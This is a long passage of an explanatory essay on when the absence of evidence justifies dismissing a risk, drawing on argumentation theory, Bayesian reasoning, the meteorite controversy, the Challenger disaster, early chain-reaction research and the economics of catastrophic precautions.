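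In *Arguments from Ignorance*, the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton defended the argument as a common and often legitimate way to reason. In his view, it becomes sound when the reasoner can add the premise "if this were true, we would have found evidence of it". One of his cases is a thorough FBI investigation of a suspect that turns up nothing. The investigators know how thoroughly they searched, and they can reason from that. In the notation above, Walton's premise sets the detection probability at 1, which makes the argument deductively valid. Real searches fall short of that, but finding nothing in a search with a detection probability of 0.9 is still a good deal of evidence that nothing is there.

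Walton's examples of arguments from ignorance also include a gun that may or may not be loaded. If you do not know that it is unloaded, he wrote, you infer that it is loaded. Hinton objects that people infer only that the gun might be loaded, and handle it accordingly. Here too, the lack of evidence is uninformative, because a loaded gun and an empty one look the same from a distance. Hinton is right about what to believe and Walton is right about what to do, which can differ greatly. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* likewise holds that some arguments from ignorance are cogent even where we would not have known the truth.

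The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst never accepted Walton's exceptions. They hold that anyone who argues from ignorance overlooks the option of taking no position. A court that acquits for lack of evidence is not an exception, they say, because it finds only that the prosecution has not proved guilt. *Conceptualizing fallacies* concludes that the two camps judge most cases alike and differ mainly in what they call them. The difference is more than verbal for the pooh-pooh argument, though, because its user moves from "not proven" to "never was, is not and never will be", and that step requires something like Walton's extra premise.

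### "I would have heard about it by now"

Most people rely on others to do their searching. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg set out what has to be in place before someone can know that a thing is false because she would otherwise have heard of it. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* illustrates his account with Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim because the newspapers have not reported it. Goldberg asks for five things:

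- Some source makes it its business to report on such matters.
- That source reliably uncovers and publishes them.
- Enough time has passed for it to have done so.
- Victoria would come across the report.
- She has come across none.

The last item is the silence itself, and the other four determine the detection probability. All four must hold for detection, so it is unreliable if a few of them are moderately doubtful. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the detection probability is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Silence would then lower a prior of 1% only to about 0.6%. In Victoria's case the four are far more likely to hold, since every newspaper in the country would report a war within the hour.

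The same paper contrasts her with Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s. He overhears a colleague say that the police keep pulling over black drivers in the colleague's neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. Jim decides that if this were true he would have read about it in the Detroit Free Press, but he is wrong. The paper argues that racial prejudice makes news organisations less likely to report such things, and that the structure of an unjust society makes published reports less likely to reach people like Jim. A newspaper that would certainly report a war may be a poor source on what the police do in his own city. Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that silence can justify disbelief if, for a high proportion of claims, a person has evidence from her source exactly when the claim is true. A newspaper could meet that standard overall and still fail on a particular subject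 such as local policing.

Jim also had some positive evidence, because he had overheard his colleague's remark. By Peirce's rule, the pooh-pooh argument should no longer have applied once he heard it. Bayes's rule lets him weigh the remark against the newspaper's silence by multiplying the odds by a factor for each. Suppose that the colleague was 20 times as likely to say this if it was true as if it was false, and that Jim had a one in ten chance of learning about it from the newspaper if it was true. The silence multiplies the odds by 0.9, so together they multiply the odds by 18. Victoria also has a colleague's word, but the newspapers' silence about a war is strong enough evidence to outweigh it.

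### How people rate arguments from silence

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, proposed that the textbook fallacies are weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones. In their experiment, people found an argument more convincing when it rested on fifty tests than on one, and when the listener already leaned toward the conclusion. Participants also found "this drug is toxic, because a toxic effect was observed" more convincing than "this drug is not toxic, because no toxic effect was observed".

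That last preference is often correct. Suppose a test catches 70% of toxic drugs and clears 95% of safe ones, and a drug is equally likely to be toxic or safe. A positive result makes it 93% likely that the drug is toxic, while a negative result makes it only 76% likely that it is safe. Many clinical and psychological tests are also better at avoiding false alarms than at catching every case.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, followed this up with two experiments at Cardiff University. In the first, 73 students and staff read short dialogues on four topics, such as whether privatising public transport is beneficial, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be. The dialogues varied in the source of the evidence, the listener's initial belief, and whether the conclusion was positive or negative. Evidence from a reliable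 source, such as a research body, received an average rating of 5.58, compared with 3.21 for an unreliable one, such as passers-by in a television street interview. The other differences were smaller. Positive conclusions averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, while dialogues with a listener who was "fairly convinced" at the start averaged 4.47, compared with 4.32 for one who "sort of believed". All three differences were statistically significant. The two starting beliefs were so close together that the small effect of initial belief doesn't show that people neglect priors. In the dialogue printed in the paper, the experts state an opinion, so the negative versions may not have tested silence at all.

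The second experiment dealt with a possible objection, that the real fallacy is to infer that something exists because nobody has said that it does not. Hahn and colleagues answer with the example of a staff picnic. The organiser tells you that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. If nobody has replied yet, this is no evidence that he is coming, but if everybody has replied, he is coming. Between these extremes, your confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies.

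The researchers gave 72 undergraduates arguments about a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and a newspaper archive that might mention a secret treaty. Each student saw one form of argument per topic. Students always rated the arguments from silence lower than a direct report of the same conclusion, but the gap varied by topic. Inferring that something exists because the source does not deny it received an average rating of 3.36 overall and 6.16 for the library. Inferring that a book was absent from the library because the catalogue did not list it received 4.0. The researchers note that 3.36 is significantly above zero, but this is a weak result because zero means "not convinced at all". People clearly do not treat all arguments from silence as equally bad, though the ratings do not show whether they give the silence the right weight.

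Hahn and colleagues also reject the common explanation that the believer in ghosts wrongly shifts the burden of proof. If the lack of a disproof were good evidence, he would have met his burden by citing it. The lack of a disproof is poor evidence because nobody has a test that would be likely to detect ghosts if they existed, and because the prior probability of ghosts is low. In a later paper, Hahn and colleagues applied the idea to faint praise. Someone who reads in a reference only that a candidate is punctual and polite thinks less of him, because a referee with anything better to report would probably have reported it.

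### The same default in computers

Programmers put the pooh-pooh argument to practical use in the 1970s. An airline's database lists the flights that exist, not the millions that don't, so when a customer searches for a direct flight from Aberdeen to Lima and the program finds none, it reports that there is none. The program assumes that anything the database does not imply is false, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter called the closed-world assumption.

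Negation as failure, which Keith Clark analysed in 1978, turns a similar idea into a procedure. To decide whether "not *p*" holds, a program tries to prove *p* from all its facts and rules. If every attempt ends in failure, it treats "not *p*" as true. Clark showed that this is logically sound if the rules for *p* give all the ways *p* can be true, so that "*p* if *q*" really means "*p* if and only if *q*". If someone later adds a fact that proves *p*, the program no longer concludes "not *p*", just as Peirce required the pooh-pooh argument to give way to positive evidence.

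Hahn and colleagues report that Walton noticed the parallel with arguments from ignorance and illustrated it with a railway timetable. If the timetable does not list Hatfield as a stop for the 13:00 from King's Cross to Newcastle, a traveller may conclude that the train does not stop there. This assumes a detection probability of 1, meaning that the timetable lists every stop. Silence then multiplies the odds of a stop by zero, so the prior no longer matters unless it was already a certainty.

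When the list is incomplete, the same procedure leads to confident mistakes. A hospital record that shows no allergies may mean that the patient has none or that nobody asked, and a program that treats the two alike could get someone killed. The closed-world assumption can even produce a contradiction. If a database records only that a parcel is in Leeds or York, the program cannot prove that the parcel is in Leeds, so it concludes that the parcel is not there, and it does the same for York. *Reasoning about knowledge using defeasible logic* adopts two platitudes from Walton, that a body of knowledge can be incomplete and that it can be wrong. An airline can guard against incompleteness by making sure that staff enter every flight. A person who follows the default treats her memory as a complete list of the world's dangers, although nobody has made sure that it is complete.

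### Stones from the sky

Peirce's own example of a failed pooh-pooh argument was the eighteenth-century scientific opinion that no stones fall from the sky. Many people reported such falls. In September 1768 harvesters near Lucé, in north-western France, heard a crack like thunder and saw a stone come down. The Academy of Sciences in Paris had three of its chemists, including the young Antoine Lavoisier, examine a piece. They decided that lightning had struck an ordinary stone containing pyrite. In July 1790 a shower of stones fell around Barbotan in Gascony, and a local mayor sent in a statement backed by some 300 witnesses. The physicist Pierre Bertholon thought it sad that a whole municipality should certify a folk tale.

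The scientists had reasons to doubt that stones fell from the sky. Most of the witnesses were country people, and their accounts resembled old stories about thunderstones and rains of blood. Many followers of Newton also thought that the space between the planets contained only comets, so there was nowhere for a stone to come from. But the scientists' confidence came almost entirely from the prior, because the fact that no academician had seen a stone fall was almost worthless as evidence. Even today, people recover only around ten meteorites a year worldwide after seeing them fall, so a few dozen men in Paris could easily have gone a century without seeing one.

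It also meant that scholars heard of fewer stones, because a farmer who expected them to laugh at him kept his stone to himself. The academies were a poor detector of falling stones, somewhat like Jim's newspaper.

Ernst Chladni, a German physicist known for his work in acoustics, changed the argument with a short book in 1794. He started from a large mass of iron in Siberia, far from any volcano, that the naturalist Peter Simon Pallas had described, and collected reports of fireballs and falling stones from different countries and centuries. He had trained as a lawyer and treated the reports as testimony. He thought they agreed too well for the witnesses to have invented them separately. He also argued that fireballs move too fast to have formed in the air, and concluded that they are solid bodies arriving from space. Anyone who found this explanation credible should have given a higher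 prior probability to stones falling from the sky.

Agreement between independent witnesses is strong evidence under Bayes's rule. Suppose a sceptic starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 that stones fall from the sky, and each report is ten times as likely if they do as if they do not. Four independent reports bring him to even odds. But if all four witnesses had seen lightning and knew the same folklore, the later reports would add much less than the first. Many of Chladni's readers were unconvinced until new falls and better chemistry persuaded them. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard reported that stones from several distant falls were alike in composition and contained nickel, unlike ordinary rocks of the kind.

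On 26 April 1803 some 3,000 stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy. The French government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate, and he tried to rule out other explanations. He questioned people of different occupations in scattered villages and found that their accounts agreed. Nobody in the district had seen such stones before that day, and no local mine or foundry could have produced them. The stones lay within an ellipse about ten kilometres long. Lightning might explain one scorched rock, but it could hardly explain thousands of similar stones, foreign to the district, spread in that pattern. After Biot's report, most scientists accepted that stones fall from the sky.

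In *A Neglected Argument* Peirce described the old opinion that stones never fall from the sky as "demolished in a moment", but it took much longer than that. In 1492 a stone weighing more than a hundred kilograms fell outside Ensisheim in Alsace, and the townspeople kept it in their church for the next three centuries. One such fall is enough to refute "never", but only for people who are willing to believe it happened.

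## How much can a clean record rule out?

A clean record is a run of trials or years in which the feared event did not occur. Someone with such a record can count the trials, whereas the Paris academicians did not know how many falling stones they should have seen. If the event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it would occur at least once in *n* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is called the detection probability. Over 24 trials, this is 92% for an event with a one-in-ten chance per trial, but only 2.4% for one with a one-in-a-thousand chance. So 24 clean trials are strong evidence against a one-in-ten danger but almost no evidence against a one-in-a-thousand danger.

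### Two ways to put a number on it

If an event has not happened in *n* trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it happens on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that the chance is the same in every trial, that the trials do not affect one another, and that every value of the chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first trial.

The chance of an event after *n* clean trials can be derived without calculus by imagining darts thrown at random at a line from 0 to 1. The position of the first dart is the unknown chance of the event in each trial. Each trial is another dart, and the event happens if that dart lands to the left of the first. All *n* trials are therefore clean only if the first dart is the leftmost of the *n* + 1 darts. Each dart is equally likely to be leftmost, so the probability is 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, *n* + 1 trials are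 all clean with probability 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that the next trial is clean after *n* clean ones, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the chance that the event happens on that trial is 1/(*n* + 2).

The other standard estimate needs no prior, which is an assumption about how likely each possible chance was beforehand. It gives the largest chance that is still reasonably compatible with a record this clean. Statisticians usually set the limit at the value of *p* that would have given such a record a probability of 5%, so they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the answer is about 3/*n*. This is a 95% upper bound because any larger chance would have had a more than 95% probability of producing at least one event. It does not mean that the true chance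 has a 95% probability of being below 3/*n*, because calculating that probability requires a prior.

| Clean trials | Laplace's estimate for the next trial | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Both figures shrink slowly. To cut either to a tenth, a person needs a record about ten times as long.

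Laplace's rule also gives "it will never happen" a probability of zero, however long the clean record is, which is awkward for the pooh-pooh argument. On the rule's assumptions, the chance of getting through *m* more trials after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which falls toward zero as *m* grows. After 24 clean trials, for example, the chance of another 25 is exactly one half.

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys avoided this by reserving part of the prior for the possibility that the event's chance is exactly zero. If that part is one half, after 24 clean trials the probability that the chance is zero is 25/26, or about 96%, and the chance of the event on the next trial drops from 1 in 26 to 1 in 676. The record is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

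### Peirce's box of toys

Peirce made this complaint in *Lowell Lecture VII*, using the example of a cargo of toys. Many thousands of boxes arrive at the port of New York with ten toys in each. A customs inspector picks a box at random, takes out one toy, checks whether it is dutiable, and goes on to another box. The first five toys are all dutiable, and the question is how likely the sixth is to be dutiable too.

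Peirce's own answer was that the inspector is "tolerably safe" in concluding that the great majority of the toys are dutiable. Further sampling would correct the estimate, but without other facts he cannot know anything more exact. Perhaps such boxes always contain three duty-free toys, and five dutiable ones in a row were what Peirce called an extraordinary coincidence. (It would happen about one time in six, so he need not have called it extraordinary.)

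A follower of Laplace would go further and assume that a box is equally likely to hold any number of dutiable toys from zero to ten. If *k* of the ten toys are dutiable, the probability that five in a row are dutiable is (*k*/10)⁵. Weighting each of the eleven cases by that figure, he would find that the sixth toy is dutiable with a probability of about 0.896. Peirce accepted the rest of the calculation but called the starting assumption "monstrously unwarrantable".

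Peirce showed how much depended on this assumption by changing it. If each toy is independently as likely to be dutiable as duty-free, there are 1,024 equally likely ways to fill a box, and the odds that the sixth toy is dutiable fall to about 7 to 3. The odds fall further with larger boxes. If each box held infinitely many toys, five dutiable ones in a row would leave the odds on the sixth exactly even. Peirce remarked that common sense revolts against this, but he thought the new assumption no more absurd than Laplace's.

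Peirce held that a probability must be a ratio that would turn up in the long run, and that a number with no practical use had no meaning. He would have let the inspector assign a probability if similar cargoes kept arriving and somebody had found out how their boxes were usually filled. The 3/*n* bound fits his view better because it describes how often a procedure would expose a given chance and needs no prior. But it requires the trials to be independent, and in *Lowell Lecture VI* he insisted that people must make sure of independence and may not assume it merely because they know of no connection.

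### Twenty-four flights of the space shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died. A pair of rubber rings, called O-rings, had failed to seal a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times before without losing one.

After 24 shuttle flights without a loss, the chance of losing the next shuttle was 1 in 26, or about 4%, by Laplace's rule. The 95% upper bound was just under 12%. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance at about 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at this rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Lowering the upper bound to the managers' figure would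 have taken some 300,000 flights without a loss, or about 60,000 years at the pace of the first 24.

The record was also consistent with the managers' estimate. Working engineers told Feynman that the chance of failure was roughly 1 in 100, which gives 24 clean flights in a row a probability of 79%. If the managers were right, a clean run was almost certain. The record therefore multiplied the odds favouring the managers' estimate over the engineers' by only about 1.3, so almost all of the managers' confidence had to come from something else.

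Feynman did not find a good source for NASA management's low estimate of the shuttle's risk of failure. NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant that the probability is close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, checked the record of earlier rockets, much like looking up how earlier cargoes were packed in Peirce's example. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of the failures involved new designs with faults that engineers later fixed, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that 1 in 1,000 was achievable with the technology of the day. Each shuttle had two boosters, so the risk per flight was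 about double.

Feynman estimated the risk from the shuttle's main engines using a record that included failures. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the chance of a surprise at 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting known, unsolved problems. The engines' manufacturer estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The managers again said 1 in 100,000.

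NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The loss rate of 1 in 68 was fairly close to what the engineers had told Feynman. Laplace's rule, which used only the number of flights, overestimated the risk by a factor of between two and three, while the managers underestimated it by a factor of more than a thousand.

### What counts as clean

Every shuttle came back from the 24 flights, but on several of them hot gas had burned into the O-rings or blown past them, which the designers had never intended. By Peirce's rule, this positive evidence of danger should have ended any appeal to the lack of evidence. The managers instead took each safe return as a sign that flying with damaged rings was acceptable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot gives little reassurance about the next.

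On an earlier flight, 51-C, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge. An engineer designs it to carry three times the expected load in case the load is heavier, or the steel weaker, than she thinks. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

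The turbine blades in the main engines had a similar history. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked blade as a failure, and inspectors found many cracks. NASA then proposed to count only blades that broke completely. Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed by that definition. People can make a record look clean by changing what they count, which is a reason to fix the definition in advance, as Peirce required for sampling.

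According to *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, managers at NASA and its contractor first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process "the normalization of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) applies the phrase to Columbia as well. Pieces of insulating foam had repeatedly broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle, and people at NASA came to regard this as normal.

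Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, argues that hindsight makes the Challenger disaster look easier to prevent than it was. Nobody could have known beforehand that the O-rings would be the part to fail, so NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious. This argument is fair for the years before the accident but weaker for the night before the launch. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, recounts that engineers from the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned that evening that the cold could freeze the rings and cause a disaster. They were asking for a delay because of a specific part and a specific weather forecast.

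### When the conditions change

The cold mattered because it stiffens rubber, and a stiff ring does not spring back to close a gap. The commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* records that the manufacturer had first advised in writing against any launch below 53 °F (12 °C), the temperature of the joints on flight 51-C, the coldest launch until then. Amy Shira Teitel writes for History.com that the launch pad was at 36 °F (2 °C) on the morning of the accident. So all 24 launches in NASA's record had taken place in milder weather. Laplace's rule and the 3/*n* bound both assume that the chance stays the same from trial to trial, and a longer record does not help when that assumption fails.

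People can also change the conditions on purpose. In the spring of 1940, Scientific American ran *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen*, an article by staff writer Jean Harrington. Physicists had discovered about a year earlier that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. The splitting atom releases more neutrons, which might split other atoms, and some readers had begun to fear an explosion. Harrington reported that French physicists had tried to start such a chain reaction and found that it "runs down and stops like an unwound clock".

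The French team, under Frédéric Joliot, had put a large mass of uranium in water. A chain reaction keeps going only if the neutrons from each split atom split at least one more atom on average. Slow neutrons are much better at this than fast ones, and water slows them, but ordinary water also absorbs too many, so each split atom in Joliot's tank led to fewer than one more on average. A commentator on Harrington's article explains that the result could have been different with heavy water or very pure graphite, which slow neutrons while absorbing far fewer, or with uranium enriched in the isotope that splits most readily. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite, and the first atomic bombs followed in 1945.

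Harrington was right that the samples in the laboratories would not blow up New York, but was wrong to generalize from them to all uranium. According to *Don't Worry*, futurist Anders Sandberg's blog post on the article, the French physicists had cautioned that their result might hold only for the particular conditions of their experiment. Harrington repeated the caution, then added that most scientists thought the result "very likely true in general".

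In 1972 French scientists discovered that a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon had sustained a chain reaction nearly two billion years earlier. Until then, uranium ore had seemed to provide an even longer record in support of the same conclusion, having lain in the ground for billions of years with no known chain reaction. At Oklo, ordinary groundwater had slowed the neutrons, which was enough to sustain the reaction because uranium then contained about four times as much of the isotope that splits readily.

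According to Sandberg, a result can be carried over to new circumstances only if its conditions cannot be changed, it extends smoothly beyond them, or the thing shown to be impossible is relevant to the risk. He joins these criteria with "or", but the last looks like a requirement in every case. His example is the claim that AI systems will always make things up, which may be true without making them safe, since people also make things up and can still be dangerous. Uranium met neither of the first two criteria, because engineers could change both the material around it and the uranium itself. Challenger met neither as well, because the weather could change and nobody understood the damage to the rings well enough to predict the effect of a colder morning. Extending a result smoothly usually depends on knowing why it holds, and physicists have to supply that explanation when they argue that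 an experiment cannot end in disaster.

Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, think that this problem will get worse. They argue that technology is letting people deliberately affect more and more of the universe, which makes it harder to predict, so past experience will become a poorer guide to the future. In 1945 astronomers could forecast the 1986 return of Halley's Comet with great confidence. Astronomers now have better instruments and theories, and they forecast its next return for 28 July 2061. Yet Ćirković and Walker hold that we should be less sure of this date than people in 1945 were of theirs, because by 2061 many governments and companies may be able to knock a comet off course.

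They also cite climate forecasts, in which much more of the spread in predicted temperatures for 2100 comes from different assumptions about policy and technology than from different models of the physics.

The premise about deliberate action seems too broad. A thermostat makes a room's temperature easier to predict, and a timetable does the same for trains. Ćirković and Walker support the premise mainly by comparing the natural sciences with the social sciences, which have a much worse record of prediction. But many of the things people control are machines built to behave regularly. A narrower claim is enough to undermine a clean record. People can deliberately put a thing into a state it has never been in, and its past behaviour may then be of little use for predicting what it will do, even if the new state is regular. For example, a nuclear reactor is more predictable than the weather,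 but nobody could have predicted its behaviour by watching uranium ore.

### How people read a clean record

Few people calculate anything when they learn from a clean record. Psychologists have studied what people do instead by comparing choices made from a description of the odds with choices made from experience. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig et al., 2004) reports the best-known experiment, in which 100 students were given six choices, each between two gambles. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw only two buttons on a screen. Each press drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button, and students could press for free as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

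In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction we would expect if the button-pressers gave the rare outcome less weight.

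Most of the students had stopped early. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times in total before choosing. A student who divided her presses evenly between the two buttons would have tried the gamble seven or eight times, and the chance of never seeing a loss that occurs 10% of the time in that many draws is between 43% and 48%. A student who had not seen the loss did not know it existed, just as Peirce's passenger had never thought of an explosion.

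Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) later pooled this research in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*, which covers more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap appeared in the pooled data, but its size depended on the kind of problem, and it tended to be larger when one of the options was safe. The main cause was that people drew too few samples to see all the possible outcomes. The stakes in such experiments are small, so participants have little reason to keep sampling. A smaller gap remained even in studies where people had seen the rare outcome about as often as its probability implied, so they also seem to treat what they have observed somewhat differently from what they have read.

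Evidence from floods suggests that the habit persists when the stakes are high. Yudkowsky quotes the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains are "very much prisoners of their experience" and seem to treat the worst recent flood as the worst they need to worry about. Many refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily. Dams and levees can make this worse by stopping the small floods, so the record looks cleaner, and people take fewer precautions and build on the plain. Yudkowsky cites research from 1978 which found that the rarer floods that followed did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose. He suspects that people underestimate the risk of human extinction in the same way, since nobody has lived through one.

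## Why does the rule fail for catastrophes?

Human extinction would leave nobody to learn that dismissing it had been a mistake. In *Lowell Lecture VII*, Peirce defends the pooh-pooh argument on the grounds that its errors eventually come to light. That defence holds only if someone survives the error and hears about it, if the error does less harm than the good that came from dismissing other things correctly, and if the past would look different to people in a dangerous world than in a safe one. A catastrophe can leave no survivors, or do more harm than any number of correct dismissals can outweigh. Philosophers disagree about whether it also distorts the record of the past.

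### Peirce's two packs of cards

Twenty-five years before the Lowell lectures, Peirce came close to this problem in his 1878 essay *The Doctrine of Chances*, later collected in *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923). He defined the probability of a kind of inference as the proportion of cases in which it leads from true premises to a true conclusion. A single inference is either right or wrong, so by this definition probability means nothing when applied to one case.

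He then imagined a man who must draw a card from one of two packs. One pack holds 25 red cards and a black one, and the other holds 25 black cards and a red one. A red card will bring him eternal happiness, and a black card will bring him eternal misery. Peirce wrote that the man should clearly prefer the mostly red pack, but his own theory made it hard to say why, because the man draws only once. If he chooses the mostly red pack and gets the black card, he can say that he acted reasonably, but that would only show that his reason was worthless to him.

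Even someone who takes many risks cannot be certain that their good and bad luck will even out, because death limits everyone to a finite number of inferences. Peirce thought that living forever would not help either, because an immortal man would eventually see everything he had trusted fail him.

Peirce's solution was that "logic is rooted in the social principle". The man at the card table cannot reason logically while he cares only about his own fate. Someone who cared equally about every possible case could, because about 25 in 26 people who draw from the mostly red pack get a red card, compared with 1 in 26 who draw from the mostly black one. A man incapable of so much sympathy can still copy that person's choice. Peirce compared him with a soldier who runs to scale a wall, expecting to die but knowing that the fort will fall if the whole regiment rushes forward with him.

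Peirce held that the community a logical person identifies with must have no limits. It must extend beyond the present geological epoch and include every race of beings with whom people could exchange ideas, even indirectly.

### A community that can end

This answer works fairly well for the exploding steamship. A passenger who drowns cannot use what he has learned, but shipbuilders, insurers and inspectors hear about the wreck and can make the next boiler safer.

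Nobody can do this if the whole community is on board. Peirce admitted that there is no reason to think the human race, or any other intelligent race, will exist forever, but he thought there could be no reason against it either. This was enough for him because logic, he argued, only requires people to have certain sentiments, and the facts do not forbid "a hope, or calm and cheerful wish" that the community will outlast any date one could name.

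Such a hope may be a good motive for reasoning, but if humanity dies out because of something it dismissed, no human will be left to correct the mistake. Another race of beings might one day work out what happened. That would arguably satisfy Peirce's requirement that the truth come to light, but it would not help the people who made the mistake.

Peirce's reason for choosing the mostly red pack still holds even if no one draws twice, because it concerns all possible cases of that kind. A community that faces one such draw can think of itself as one of many imaginary communities in the same position. This reasoning is rather weak by Peirce's own standards, since he wanted a probability to correspond to a real series of events. Many later theorists avoid the difficulty by treating a probability as a degree of confidence, which a person can have about a single event.

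Peirce's view also gives people a reason to protect the community. If sound reasoning depends on a long run, a habit that endangers the long run undermines its own justification. Peirce did not draw this conclusion about the pooh-pooh argument, but he would probably have had some sympathy with it, since he wrote that anyone who would not sacrifice his own soul to save the whole world is illogical in all his inferences taken together.

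People could still correct the mistake of dismissing some threats to humanity. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments, and people would have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it. A slow disaster might give them time to change their minds. The appeal to survivors fails when the first evidence people would accept comes too late for them to act.

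### The break-even probability

A mistake that leaves plenty of survivors can still cost too much. Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and would certainly prevent a loss of *L*, which would otherwise occur with probability *p*. The expected loss without the precaution is *p* × *L*, so the precaution is worth buying, on average, if

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

The ratio *C* ÷ *L* is the break-even probability. A precaution that costs $100 breaks even at 1% if the loss is $10,000, and at 1 in 100,000 if the loss is $10 million. If the precaution removes only half the risk, the break-even probability doubles.

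The pooh-pooh argument leaves out the harm done by a false alarm and by a miss. This matters little when the two harms are about equal, but one large loss can change the result completely. For example, a town might face 1,000 possible disasters, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. It can remove any of them at a cost of 0.001. Of these, 999 would each cause a loss of 1, and the other would cause a loss of 10,000.

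| Policy | Cost of precautions | Expected cost of disasters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everything | 0 | 1.0999 | about 1.10 |
| Guard against everything | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Guard only against the large disaster | 0.001 | 0.0999 | about 0.10 |

Dismissing everything is the most expensive policy, although each dismissal has a 99.99% chance of being right. The large disaster accounts for 1.00 of the 1.0999 in expected losses. Guarding against everything is hardly any better, because the town spends nearly all its money on disasters that are not worth preventing. Prevention breaks even at a probability of 1 in 1,000 for a small disaster and 1 in 10 million for the large one, and the actual probability of each, 1 in 10,000, lies between the two. Because the disasters are equally probable, no ignoring threshold (a fixed probability below which people give a possibility no weight, whatever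 the stakes) could treat the large one differently from the small ones.

Experience would probably mislead the townspeople. If the disasters are independent, there is a 90% chance that none happens. In that case, a mayor who dismissed all 1,000 would have a perfect record and lower costs than a cautious neighboring town.

In the example, later successes also cannot make up for the miss. By dismissing the 999 small disasters, the town saves about 0.9 on average each time it faces such a set. It would have to do this more than 11,000 times to recover the loss from one large disaster, but a large disaster happens on average once every 10,000 times. The town therefore falls further behind on average, even if it survives each large disaster and carries on.

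Real towns do not know their probabilities this precisely, and people who follow the default usually have no estimates. Still, to justify a dismissal they need only show that the probability is below the break-even figure. A decent record might show that the probability of a small disaster is below 1 in 1,000, but almost no record could show that the probability of a catastrophe is below its break-even figure of 1 in 10 million.

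### Repeated exposure

Expected cost is an average, and Peirce warned that an average can hide the risk of ruin. His example was the martingale, a betting system in which the gambler bets $1 and doubles his bet after every loss. If he loses three times, he is down $7. He then bets $8, and if he wins, he is $1 ahead. As long as he can afford the next bet, his first win leaves him $1 richer than when he started.

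Suppose he bets on a fair coin and has $1,023, enough for ten bets in a row. He wins his dollar unless he loses all ten bets, which happens once in 1,024 attempts and costs him everything he has. His average gain is zero, but he could play the system for weeks and think it reliably made money.

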